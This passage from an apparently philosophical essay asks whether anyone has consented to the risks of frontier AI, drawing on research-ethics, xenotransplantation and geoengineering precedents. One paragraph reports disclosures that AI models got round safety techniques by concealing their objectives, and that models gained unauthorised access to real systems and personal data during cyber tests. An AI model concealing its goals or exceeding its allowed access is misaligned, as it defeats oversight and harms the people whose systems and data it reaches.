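An adult who accepts an app's terms does give permission, and a court will often hold her to terms she hasn't read. But a contract can bind someone who didn't understand it, whereas informed consent requires understanding. The ethicist Odia Kane (2026) notes in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that most internet users don't read the terms before using an app. A researcher who knew that most of her volunteers had signed the consent form without reading it would have to address the problem.

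A chatbot's terms cover matters such as payment, privacy and what the customer may use it for. O'Neill argued that consent is narrow, so even a user who reads and accepts every line hasn't agreed that the company may build a machine that outperforms humans at everything.

A child can't consent to much, and a parent's permission has limits. American research rules generally let parents of a healthy child agree only to minimal risk, unless the study might benefit the child directly. It would be strange if a parent could accept a far larger risk for the child by accepting the terms of a homework app.

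When a firm buys an AI model and tells a competent employee to draft letters with it, she may understand the technology better than her boss does. But the firm accepted the terms, and she can refuse only by risking her job. A person who never uses AI meets none of the conditions for consent except competence. Even if every user gave perfect consent, companies would still owe non-users the same duties, because users can waive only the duties owed to themselves.

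### Agreeing to something that will change

Some philosophers think that nobody could give informed consent to certain kinds of AI, however carefully they read the terms. Informed consent requires people to know what they are agreeing to, but some AI systems can change how they work over time in ways that nobody can know at the moment of consent. Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, calls this the problem of radical ignorance.

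*I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?*, an article from the AI model host Hugging Face, gives the example of a voice actor who agrees to record an audiobook. Someone could later use an AI trained on the recording to make political endorsements in the actor's voice. People can find new uses like this even if the system doesn't change. Products also change, so a customer who signed up for a chatbot that answered questions may now have an agent that can read her email.

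Steinberg replies that radical ignorance also exists outside AI, in situations where people seem able to consent. A patient having exploratory surgery, for example, can't know what the surgeon will find or exactly what he will do about it, but most people would say she has validly agreed to the operation. Steinberg argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect the person's autonomy in other ways. In the patient's case, a medical regulator has licensed the surgeon and can strike him off, the hospital has checked his credentials, and she can refuse further treatment when she wakes up.

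This is a good answer for users, and it suggests what a company would have to provide, such as warnings before major changes, a way for users to leave with their data, and outside checks on whether it kept its promises. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* similarly proposes replacing the single "I agree" with permission that people reconsider as the system's abilities grow. But people who click through one form without reading it will probably do the same with later ones.

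The reply doesn't help much with catastrophic risk. The surgical patient can trust her hospital partly because it has done thousands of operations and knows roughly how often they go wrong. She can also stop the treatment, whereas nobody can withdraw from an AI catastrophe.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic has disclosed AI's risks at length and in fair detail, but for people who might buy its shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before first selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the filing's 335 pages are about risks. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had earlier used 38 pages to describe its risks.

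The most widely quoted sentence in Anthropic's prospectus is more guarded than the headlines about it. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't use appropriate safeguards, oversight and security (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). Direct Message News seems right that critics who treat this as a confession skip the conditions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), makes the opposite complaint, which also seems fair, that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down.

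Other warnings are more concrete. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might make their alignment harder to measure. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

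Before the filing, The State of AI, a small website, predicted that the lawyers would translate catastrophic risk into regulation, reputation and liability. They did a good deal of this. Anthropic says, for example, that if its models develop too fast for its safety measures, this could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm that could hurt the business. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. To an investor, that is a possible uninsured loss, but it also means that if the farmer who has never been online survived, there might be nobody able to compensate her.

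Anthropic did not hide from the public what it told investors, since anyone can read the prospectus for free. Amodei's public statements have also been blunter than that guarded sentence. Nolan reports that he put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a researcher who had just left the company warned that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%.

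But people don't necessarily learn a fact when it is published. A podcast guest quoted by Daily Maverick claimed that the heads of the leading labs privately put the chance of everyone dying at 20%, and asked whether eight billion people know this. Many of them surely don't know even what the labs say in public. Investors also have to do some searching to find the risks. Anthropic's website for the share sale prominently displays a passage about faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases, while the risk section of the prospectus begins on page 26.

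Investors also have a choice. They bought $81.3 billion of shares in November, and others presumably read the same pages and didn't buy. Anthropic doesn't need the farmer's agreement, although its directors have to weigh her interests. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. The farmer would be materially affected by a catastrophe. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects most of the board.

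### What the critics tell the public

In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, launched the campaign *Do not accept* with the creative agency Don't Panic. The campaign's website parodies terms of service. Each clause begins "You accept that", continues with something alarming about AI companies, and ends with "You don't have to accept this". According to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI's chief executive said the aim was for people to "see what they're being signed up for, and say no".

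The clause about broken promises bears on consent. MIRI points out that Anthropic committed in 2023 to pausing development if it lacked adequate safety measures, and dropped the commitment in 2026. Someone who chose Anthropic's products because of that promise is like a patient who signs a consent form and whose surgeon then changes the procedure. Dropping the commitment also weakens the institutional reply to radical ignorance, which depends on institutions staying reliable while the technology changes.

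Another clause reads "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone." MIRI puts the figure "38–51 of every 100 AI researchers" beside it, from a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, found that between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave *at least a 10% chance* to advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. A reader of the clause would naturally conclude that about half of AI researchers think AI will very likely kill everyone, which is a much stronger claim. The median answer was 5% or 10%, again depending on the wording, and 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by comparison, reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%.

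MIRI's leaders sincerely believe, and have argued at length, that AI is very likely to kill everyone if companies carry on. Researchers may also have become more worried since 2023. But the survey doesn't support the sentence beside it, and this matters more in a campaign about consent than in an ordinary advertisement. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that false beliefs can undermine consent just as ignorance can. The same should go for refusal. Someone who says no because she thinks half the experts expect her to die hasn't made an informed decision either.

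MIRI could have written that the typical researcher in the survey put the chance of disaster at 5% or more, which is alarming enough. The campaign also does little to help people understand the danger. rcc, who is sympathetic to its aims, complains that the campaign never defines superintelligence and that the film gives no reason to think superintelligence is dangerous. A doctor who told a patient only that an operation threatened everything she loved would not have explained the risks.

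### Whether using AI counts as agreeing to it

Some defenders of the companies would say that none of this paperwork matters, because people have given implied consent by using AI. ChatGPT spread faster than almost any product before it, and most of its users tried it voluntarily.

John Locke made a similar argument about governments in 1689. Most people have never promised to obey the state they live in, but Locke thought that anyone who enjoys its protection, even by travelling on its roads, has tacitly agreed to obey its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages can't freely choose to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

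The farmer is in the position of Hume's passenger, except that she can't even jump. A chatbot user chose to open an account and use the product, but the risk existed anyway. If the passenger wakes up hungry and eats the captain's food, he hasn't approved the voyage. In the same way, someone who fears an AI catastrophe can sensibly let a chatbot help with her tax return, because doing her taxes by hand would make no noticeable difference to the danger. Her use of the chatbot is evidence that she finds it useful, but almost no evidence that she accepts the risk.

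A defender could argue that users collectively influence AI development. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it would have struggled to pay for new models without customers. Users may therefore share some responsibility for the risks, as people who fly do for climate change. But contributing to a risk isn't the same as agreeing to bear it, let alone agreeing on behalf of others. Brian Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, observes that bystanders hit by a self-driving car were never asked to sign a consent form. The passenger's decision to get in the car doesn't count as the bystanders' consent.

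Avoiding AI is also hard. Kane describes the usual choices as turning off certain settings or not using a product at all. Someone who turns off location tracking on social media may find that her taxi app still records it, and someone who gives up her smartphone may lose touch with her community. If an employer sorts applications with AI, a job applicant can avoid it only by not applying. These difficulties don't always make a choice involuntary, since people give up many things for their principles. But the harder it is to refuse, the less we can infer about consent from someone's not refusing.

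A defender who treats conduct such as a student's use of ChatGPT as consent should, to be consistent, also treat resistance to AI as refusal. Kane mentions white-collar workers who resist using AI and drivers in California who have organised against self-driving cars. Many people also tell pollsters that they want AI developed more slowly.

Wong discusses another version of implied consent, which infers what risks people accept from their behaviour in similar situations. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is roughly 1%, and most Americans drive anyway, so perhaps they would also accept a 1% risk from AI. But Chauncey Starr, the engineer who pioneered this approach in 1969, estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from ones others impose on them. Applying his very rough ratio to the 1% lowers the acceptable risk from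 AI to about 1 in 100,000, far below the estimates of the researchers in Grace's survey.

Wong doubts that the method works for a technology like AI. It requires an objective measure of risk, which nobody has when the probabilities are unknown. It also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and carry over from one kind of decision to another. Under this method, the decision is up to whichever experts do the comparing, who could announce that people had consented without speaking to any of them.

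### What informed people would agree to

A defender might stop claiming actual consent and argue instead that people *would* agree to frontier AI if they understood it. Whether they would depends heavily on what we assume about the odds and the benefits, as a simplified calculation shows.

Suppose a woman cares only about how long she will live. Without advanced AI she has *n* years left. If AI goes well, better medicine gives her *g* more years, and if it goes badly, which has probability *p*, she dies at once. With AI she can expect (1 − *p*)(*n* + *g*) years, so she should agree to it if

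*p* < *g* / (*n* + *g*).

A 20-year-old who has 60 years left and would gain ten more from AI should accept a risk of up to 10/70, or about 14%. She should therefore accept a 10% risk, the bottom of Amodei's range, but refuse a 25% risk, the top. A 70-year-old who has 15 years left and would also gain ten should accept a risk of up to 40%. If AI would add only one year, the limits fall to about 1.6% for the 20-year-old and 6% for the 70-year-old.

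Whether someone would consent also depends on the alternative. Suppose that developing AI more slowly would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, and that the 20-year-old would lose only one of her ten extra years by waiting. She could then expect about 68 years, compared with 63 at the companies' current pace and 60 if nobody builds advanced AI. So she would accept the current pace if the only alternative were no advanced AI, but not if slower development were possible. The 70-year-old might lose most of her extra years by waiting, in which case she would prefer the current pace.

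Real people care about more than their own lifespans. Someone who has children, or who cares whether humanity has a future, should accept less risk than this, while someone whose child has an incurable disease might accept more. Wong raises the deeper problem that people disagree about what makes a life or a society good. Some would be delighted if machines did all the work, while others would find such a life pointless even if it were perfectly safe. Giving both groups the same information wouldn't make them agree. It might not even settle *p*, since some of the best-informed people, such as Bengio and LeCun, already disagree about it.

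Even if everyone would agree, it isn't clear what that would justify. Wong cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose example is a man who owns a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have sold it for 100 dollars if anyone had offered, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. Nobody can make him sell it for 100 dollars on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday. He never agreed to anything, and the fact that he would have isn't a weaker kind of agreement.

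Even if hypothetical consent binds nobody, it could still be a useful test of whether a policy is reasonable. But as Wong points out, the values behind the test then justify the policy, and consent becomes redundant. If people would accept frontier AI because its benefits outweigh its risks, a defender may as well argue directly that the benefits outweigh the risks. That would be a serious argument for the companies, but it wouldn't address Yampolskiy's complaint that nobody consented.

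## Why individual consent cannot be obtained from everyone

An AI company that accepted premise 2 might try to ask everyone on Earth for permission before releasing its next model. Hansson, who posed the boundary problem of research ethics, gave reasons in 2006 to think this kind of attempt would fail. Several philosophers had proposed extending informed consent from medicine to engineering, land use and business. Hansson objected that nobody can say precisely whom a decision in these fields affects, that requiring consent would give each affected person a veto, and that informed consent asks people to accept a finished proposal when they should have helped to work it out.

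### Finding the people to ask

Hansson, as quoted by Mollen, wrote that "the persons whose consent should be sought cannot be identified". Mollen calls this the identification problem and distinguishes a conceptual version from a practical one. The conceptual version arises with gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Scientists think they should involve the local community before a field trial, but they disagree about who belongs to it. The practical version arose in Tempe, where Uber could have said that its test cars endangered anyone using the roads but couldn't have known that Elaine Herzberg would be crossing one.

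Catastrophic risk from AI affects everyone, so there is little doubt about whose consent would be needed. The effects of smaller harms are harder to trace. For example, an image generator affects an illustrator who loses commissions, and perhaps also the shop where she buys her paint.

Asking everyone for consent is impractical because nobody has a list of everyone alive, and with more than 100 million births a year, a list would be out of date before anyone finished it. But Mollen points out that the difficulty of getting consent depends on how much control the experimenter has. Facebook could tell exactly whose news feeds it was altering, but the Dutch police couldn't tell who would walk past when they tested mood-altering street lights and software for spotting fights in a nightlife street in Eindhoven. An AI company can identify its users, but not everyone else its systems affect.

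The political scientists Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi reject this excuse. "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions," they write in a passage Mollen quotes. That seems right for users, because a company that can show a new feature to a billion people can also ask them for consent. For the wider public, McDermott and Hatemi suggest radio, billboards and phone alerts, which would inform people but wouldn't collect their answers.

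A company that gave up on consent would still need to know whom it was exposing if it wanted to compensate them later. Mollen's example is the French nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara around 1960. By the time France accepted responsibility and offered compensation in 2010, many of the people affected had died or were hard to identify. Nomads had also collected radioactive scrap metal from the test sites and melted it into jewellery and kitchen utensils, which carried the contamination well beyond the desert.

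Still, this is probably the weakest of Hansson's objections. A company with enough money and patience could reach most of the world's adults, though it would then have to decide what to do about those who refused.

### Eight billion vetoes

Consent means little unless people can refuse, so asking for it gives each person a veto. In Häggström's taxi, giving each of the three passengers a veto is practical. If each has a 1% chance of refusing to jump the bridge, all three will agree about 97% of the time.

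The arithmetic changes with the number of people. If *N* people each refuse with probability *p*, independently of one another, the chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*Np*</sup>

when *p* is small. Take 8 billion people, and suppose that each has only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing. We should then expect 8,000 refusals, and the chance of unanimity is about e<sup>−8,000</sup>, a decimal point followed by 3,474 zeros before the first other digit. For an even chance of unanimity, *Np* must be no more than about 0.69, so each person's probability of refusing must be below about one in 11.5 billion.

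A refusal rate of one in a million is very low, and more people than that would probably refuse by mistake. Even a free and harmless cure for cancer would fail to get everyone's consent, so the calculation isn't specific to AI. A critic therefore can't treat the lack of unanimous consent as evidence that people object to AI, let alone that it is dangerous.

The absurdly small number depends on the assumption that people decide independently, but people listen to their families, priests and politicians. Suppose the overall refusal rate stays at one in a million, but people decide in blocks of 1,000 who all give the same answer. We should then expect eight of the 8 million blocks to refuse, and the chance that everyone consents rises to e<sup>−8</sup>, or about one in 3,000. With blocks of a million people, it would be over 99%.

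But the calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to refuse, and unanimity is less likely if they aren't. A single person who is certain to refuse makes it impossible. Yampolskiy, who wanted a moratorium, would presumably refuse, as would many people who have seen MIRI's campaign. Some people who didn't mind the release might threaten to refuse unless the company paid them.

### Why medicine can live with refusals

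A critic may see this as special pleading. A doctor who can't find volunteers for a trial isn't allowed to run it on people who refused. She has to give up the trial, and Jonas would say that progress was optional anyway. The critic may therefore ask why a company that can't get permission should be allowed to proceed just because it needed permission from so many people.

Researchers can be too quick to decide that consent is impracticable. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* argues that more and more trials on whole groups waive consent without proper justification, often citing the group-based nature of the treatment or the aim of reflecting everyday practice.

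Medicine can respect every refusal because a refusal usually stops only one person's treatment. If one patient in a hundred turns down an operation, the other 99 can still have it. This remains true when thousands of people are involved. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* describes a tuberculosis trial, Thibela TB, with more than 78,000 participants. The researchers randomly assigned entire mining communities but still sought consent from individuals, which was possible because each person received the treatment separately.

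Individual consent doesn't work for a shared exposure, such as fluoride in a town's water. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* notes that when a treatment is given to a whole community at once, one person's refusal is often in effect "rendered meaningless". If the town honoured a resident's refusal by leaving the fluoride out, she would have decided for everybody. The usual reason for giving her a veto is that she should have authority over her own body and life, but that authority doesn't obviously extend to her neighbours.

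The critic could answer that someone who refuses to be endangered isn't deciding for anyone else, just as a pedestrian who doesn't want to be run over isn't deciding for the driver. This is persuasive when the danger is grave and the driver could easily stop, but a general right to refuse risk would forbid too much. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if risks required actual consent, any resident could forbid everyone else to drive in her town, and they could forbid her to heat her house with coal, resulting in "a society of stalemates".

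Limiting the veto to serious risks would let people drive, but in some situations every option carries a serious risk. Suppose a river is about to flood a city, and engineers can save it only by diverting the water through a valley where a few families live. If each family has a veto, one refusal blocks the diversion, however many people live in the city. Some defenders of frontier AI see its development as a similar case, with sick people in the position of the city's residents. They may be wrong about the benefits or the danger, but a veto could stop development without anyone assessing either.

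### Shares in a decision

The Finnish philosopher Jukka Varelius defended collective informed consent against the veto objection in 2009. He argued that a veto is sometimes appropriate even in collective decisions. When it isn't, he thought a person's power over the decision should depend on how much she has at stake. In one of his examples, a landowner has no veto over the use of land that means nothing to her if other people need it to survive. By the same reasoning, a family whose home stands in the way of a new road should presumably have more say than a driver who would save two minutes by using it.

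Giving people a say in proportion to their stake works rather well for the ordinary harms of AI. Illustrators would get more say over image generators than people who want a picture for a birthday card. It helps less with catastrophe, because everyone's life is at stake and everyone would get a roughly equal say. A farmer who has never been online would have only about an eight-billionth of the say over a decision that could kill him. Varelius would also compensate people whose interests a decision overrides, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

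Some ethnically divided democracies make vetoes workable by giving them to a few large communities, each of which can block measures that threaten its vital interests. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) argues that because such vetoes can cause deadlock, they should have to pass a test of public justification, and that a community's own view of its vital interests can't be decisive. That may be sensible politics, but it is quite unlike consent, since a Jehovah's Witness can refuse a blood transfusion without persuading the hospital that her reasons are good.

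### Yes or no to a finished plan

Hansson's main objection was that people are asked to consent only after someone else has chosen a plan and probably rejected the alternatives. He thought the people affected should take part in the whole decision, including working out what the options are.

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, notes that a patient who is asked for consent has already accepted the basic premises of medicine by going to a doctor. Patients often don't mind being asked this late, because they want the same thing as their doctors. People agree much less about what technology is for. When phone companies introduced 3G, some opponents said the existing antennas were enough for sending messages and called the new ones "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Better information about radiation wouldn't have addressed that objection.

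A consent form for frontier AI would have the same defect. The 20-year-old in the earlier calculation changed her mind about the companies' current pace once slower development was an option, so her answer would depend on which alternatives the company chose to list on the form. Someone who wanted AI to discover drugs but not to keep children company couldn't say so.

A veto can give people influence over a plan before it is finished. A trade union that can reject a contract, for example, usually gets to help write it. But a union speaks for its members as a body, whereas eight billion separate people would make incompatible demands. This difference mostly shows that consent isn't enough. A person can reasonably want both to help draft the plan and to have the right to reject it.

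### People who cannot consent

Even if every competent adult agreed to the release of an AI system, the company would still lack consent from young children, adults who can't make such decisions, and people not yet born.

Research ethics has a fairly developed answer for children and for adults who lack the capacity to consent. According to *Ethical and policy issues in cluster randomized trials*, respect for persons entitles people who can't choose responsibly for themselves to protection, and justice forbids researchers to include them merely because they are convenient. An adult who has lost capacity may have left an advance directive, instructions she wrote while competent. Otherwise a proxy decides for her. If a man with dementia spent decades campaigning against nuclear power, his daughter can make a decent guess at what he would have thought of AI. A two-year-old has no such record,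 so her parents have to decide based on what is best for her.

The rules also limit what a proxy may accept. If a study poses more than minimal risk but might benefit a child, American regulations let her parents agree to it only if the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good for her as that of the available alternatives. A five-year-old might well benefit from advanced AI. But suppose again that slower development would cut the risk of death from 10% to 2% and cost her one of the ten extra years that AI would give her. If she would otherwise have 75 years left, she could expect about 82 more years with slower development and 76.5 at the current pace. On those invented figures, her parents couldn't validly accept the current pace for her, even if they accepted it for themselves. Researchers can exclude children from a trial that fails this condition, which isn't possible with a catastrophe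 that affects everyone.

In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that it is confused to object that scientists who make inheritable changes to human genes lack the consent of the people who will inherit them, because people who don't exist yet can neither give nor withhold consent. Later approval isn't consent either. If a man takes his neighbour's bicycle without asking and she later decides that she doesn't mind, she has forgiven the theft, but he still took the bicycle without her consent.

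A proxy can't consent for future people by asking what they would have chosen, because nobody knows what they will value. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas pointed out that even a better memory could be a curse to someone with things to forget. A proxy could still try to protect future people's interests, but Gunderson notes that the decision would then no longer rest on consent. It is also unclear who the proxy would be. Parents have authority over a child because they are responsible for raising her, but the parents of a child born in 2150 don't exist yet.

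Gunderson concludes that it makes no sense to say future people have a right not to be treated without their consent. If they did, doctors would wrong a future child by altering genes to spare her Tay-Sachs, a devastating inherited disease. But Gunderson still wants the present generation to protect its successors' capacity for moral agency, meaning their ability to reason about right and wrong and act accordingly. That would be a reason to worry about AI that left people unable to make moral judgements without it. This reasoning doesn't extend to extinction, since the future people would never exist. A critic worried about extinction would do better to rely on Jonas's duty to keep humanity going, which doesn't require anyone's consent.

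### Information that nobody has

Competent adults need information to give informed consent, and when a technology is new, perhaps nobody has it. Van de Poel contrasts this with medicine, where researchers usually know what a treatment might do, even if they can't say how often. Asveld traces the difference to how each field tests its products. Drug companies test medicines under controlled conditions, and doctors then prescribe them for narrow purposes. Engineers have to make assumptions about how people will use a product and what might make it fail, and different assessors make different assumptions. In the 3G dispute, outsiders could see little difference between studies that found harm and studies that found none, and someone trying to choose between Bengio's and LeCun's views on AI is in much the same position.

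Asveld concludes that technology needs more public debate than medicine does, but that the individual's judgement should be less decisive. In medicine, experts estimate the risk and the patient decides whether it is worth taking. With technology these two steps are hard to separate, so people may refuse a technology because they have misjudged the risk. That seems an odd reason to take the final say away from the people in danger, since the experts may also have misjudged it. Hansson remarks that for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Asveld concedes that she has taken medicine and technology as they are, and that respect for autonomy might instead require them to change.

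Missing information doesn't always prevent consent, since volunteers in the first human trial of a drug can knowingly accept a risk that nobody can quantify. But people can't knowingly accept social effects of AI that nobody has thought of yet. A first trial also exposes only a few volunteers, and doctors can tell later volunteers what happened to them, but there would be no later volunteers after a catastrophe that affected everyone.

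### The version of premise 2 that survives

Always requiring consent from everyone exposed to an experiment would rule out any experiment whose risks fall on the whole world, however small the risk or great the benefit. Few critics would want to defend that. But Hansson still thought consent might suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees, apparently because the company can treat them separately. It can leave one user's conversations out of its research, or one volunteer out of a study of persuasion, and carry on with the rest. Where a company can do this and the risk is more than minimal, it should need the person's consent.

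A company cannot get consent from everyone exposed to a shared risk, but it still has a duty not to endanger people without a good enough reason. Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people and asks what could override it. A larger benefit to somebody else isn't enough, because then a factory could poison its neighbours whenever the profits were high. Requiring each risky act to benefit the person it endangers is too strict, because it would rule out driving, which puts strangers at risk when they gain nothing from the journey.

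Hansson looks at the whole system of risks that people impose on one another. Drivers put up with the risk from each other's driving. A woman may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while people elsewhere live near the one that makes what she does buy. Such exchanges can still be unjust, for instance if one class does all the dangerous jobs and ends up barely better off than it would be outside society. So Hansson proposes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

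Premise 2 then has two parts. When experimenters can leave out anyone who refuses, they need individual consent for more than minimal risks, unless there is a special justification and another safeguard. For serious risks that everyone must share, they need safeguards and a justification that holds for each person exposed. The farmer could complain under the second part, since she shares the danger of frontier AI and so far gets little from it. A defender might answer that better medicines and cheaper goods will reach her eventually. Hansson's rule doesn't settle who should judge between the farmer and the defender, but a company that profits from the release is a poor choice.

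## Approval by communities, electorates and representatives

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, whose textbook made informed consent the main test for new technology, knew that engineers often can't identify the people they put at risk. For those cases they proposed two conditions, which van de Poel quotes. Somebody must widely publish the information a rational person would need, in understandable form. Then a group that "collectively represents many subjects of like interests, concerns ..." must consent as a proxy for everyone else.

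Suppose a company wants to build a dam above a village. A dozen villagers could question the engineers and decide on their neighbours' behalf. Their own homes would be at risk too, so they would probably ask better questions than a minister in the capital. Such a group is harder to find for frontier AI. Everyone is exposed to the risk of catastrophe, but a cancer patient hoping for a cure and an illustrator losing commissions have very different interests. Each would want proxies who shared her interests, and those proxies might well disagree.

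Van de Poel asks whether the group must be unanimous. If so, each member has a veto, and larger groups are much less likely to approve. Suppose 5% of people would refuse whatever they were told. A randomly chosen panel of 12 would include none of them about 54% of the time (0.95<sup>12</sup>), but a panel of 100 only about 0.6% of the time. Van de Poel doubts that majority approval is still informed consent. He thinks it may be a different way of respecting people's autonomy, and he prefers approval by a democratically legitimate body, which he calls a form of collective consent.

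Häggström also gives up on individual consent and asks for collective consent instead. Apart from the risk of extinction, he expects the AI companies' plans to cause havoc in the labour market and transform every part of society even if they succeed, and he thinks that doing this without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice against everyone. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, but in August 2025 he saw neither.

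An election is an imprecise way to get consent, though. A voter who wants slower AI and lower taxes may find no candidate who offers both, and whoever wins will claim her support for their whole programme. Häggström also doesn't say which countries would have to hold these elections.

### Pig organs and public risk

Doctors faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1990s with xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, tissues or cells into people. In 1997 virologists showed in the laboratory that retroviruses carried in the pig genome could infect human cells. A patient with a pig's kidney might catch such a virus and infect others, in the worst case starting a pandemic. The patient could consent only to her own risk, not on behalf of the people she might infect.

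*Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (Bach, Fishman and colleagues, 1998) called for a moratorium on all human xenotransplantation, although Fritz Bach, a transplant immunologist at Harvard, strongly favoured the research. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* (Cheng, 2015) reports that Bach and a colleague later asked why informed consent shouldn't apply to entire communities when an entire community bears the risk. At the very least, they wanted informed representatives of the public to take part in the decision. The FDA sided with another group, led by David Sachs, also at Harvard, which replied that local ethics committees and the FDA could assess the risk, and that patients would die while new national bodies deliberated.

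Canada took up Bach's idea. In 2001 an advisory group working at arm's length from the health ministry asked the public whether Canada should proceed with xenotransplantation and, if so, under what conditions. The group surveyed 1,519 people by telephone and held six regional forums, where a total of 107 people spent two and a half days questioning experts and talking among themselves. It found that people were more likely to oppose xenotransplantation after receiving information about it, and it advised against clinical trials for the time being.

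James Wright, a xenotransplantation researcher, found a majority in favour in the same votes. In the forums, 46% had said yes with conditions, and 19% had said no for now but possibly later. The organisers counted the 19% as opponents, while Wright added them to the 46% and concluded that about two-thirds supported xenotransplantation as a possible future treatment. Both readings are defensible, but only the organisers' reading addresses whether to start trials now. Wright's stronger objection was that nobody had properly explained Canada's draft safety standards to the participants, although a lack of regulation was one of their main worries. If he was right, the forums did not meet Martin and Schinzinger's first condition.

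Australia held its own consultation on xenotransplantation, which the first chairman of the working party compared to the public signing a communal consent form. But the working party asked how Australia should proceed, not whether it should. Most first-round respondents opposed xenotransplantation anyway. The working party nevertheless concluded that there was no significant objection in principle, though Australia's medical research council later imposed a five-year moratorium on trials. The respondents were self-selected, and few were patients who might benefit, so the working party had some reason not to treat their answers as a vote. Even so, consent requires the ability to refuse, and this kind of consultation, like the kind American rules require before emergency trials, leaves the decision to someone else.

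A national decision also couldn't protect people from other countries' experiments. From 2001, a doctor in Mexico City gave pig cells to at least 22 children and teenagers with diabetes, two of them Canadian. If either Canadian had brought a virus home, other Canadians would have been exposed to it whatever their forums had decided.

Surgeons in Maryland transplanted a genetically modified pig heart into a patient in January 2022. Hawthorne, Pierson and colleagues (2025), in *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper*, write that nobody has yet consulted the public systematically about such trials, and they propose an international process. They report no case of a patient catching a pig retrovirus, so Sachs's confidence looks reasonable so far. They want public consultation partly to prevent a backlash on social media that could delay treatments. This is a sensible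 reason, but unlike Bach's, it would no longer apply if the public stopped paying attention.

### Geoengineering and the move to legitimacy

British academics drew up the Oxford Principles in 2009 to guide research on geoengineering. The second principle, as Wong quotes it, says that researchers should, wherever possible, "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of" those affected. A researcher can notify a village by putting up a poster, or consult it and ignore the answers, but only a duty to obtain consent lets the village stop the research. According to REF's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, researchers should have to show how they have addressed the principles at each stage before moving on to the next. An AI company could do the same between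 training a model and releasing it.

David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed in 2009 that researchers should get the global public's consent, in some form, before any climate experiment large enough to alter the weather. In a later chapter, *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, they explain why this can't mean individual consent. Nobody can take part in a climate experiment unless everyone does, so a single refusal would stop it.

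They conclude that legitimacy does for collective decisions what consent does for individual ones. An institution is legitimate if it has the moral right to make binding decisions on some range of issues. For a global institution they borrow a standard from the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, which has three parts:

- Democratic states must continue to consent to it.
- It must respect human rights, keep to its stated mission and do more good than any feasible alternative.
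- It must be open enough for outsiders to monitor it, challenge its aims and penalise it when it fails.

Under the last condition, Morrow and colleagues would consider a body of benevolent experts illegitimate if the public had no effective way to check on it, even if the UN General Assembly had voted unanimously to set it up. A legitimate body can also make an illegitimate decision, for instance by voting without a quorum or by stripping an ethnic minority of its basic rights.

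The AI companies don't meet this standard, since no group of states has authorised them to make decisions for the world. Morrow and colleagues apply the standard only to experiments, and say that deploying the technology might need stricter conditions. Releasing a model to a billion people is closer to deployment, even if the company also hopes to learn from the release.

### The balloon at Kiruna

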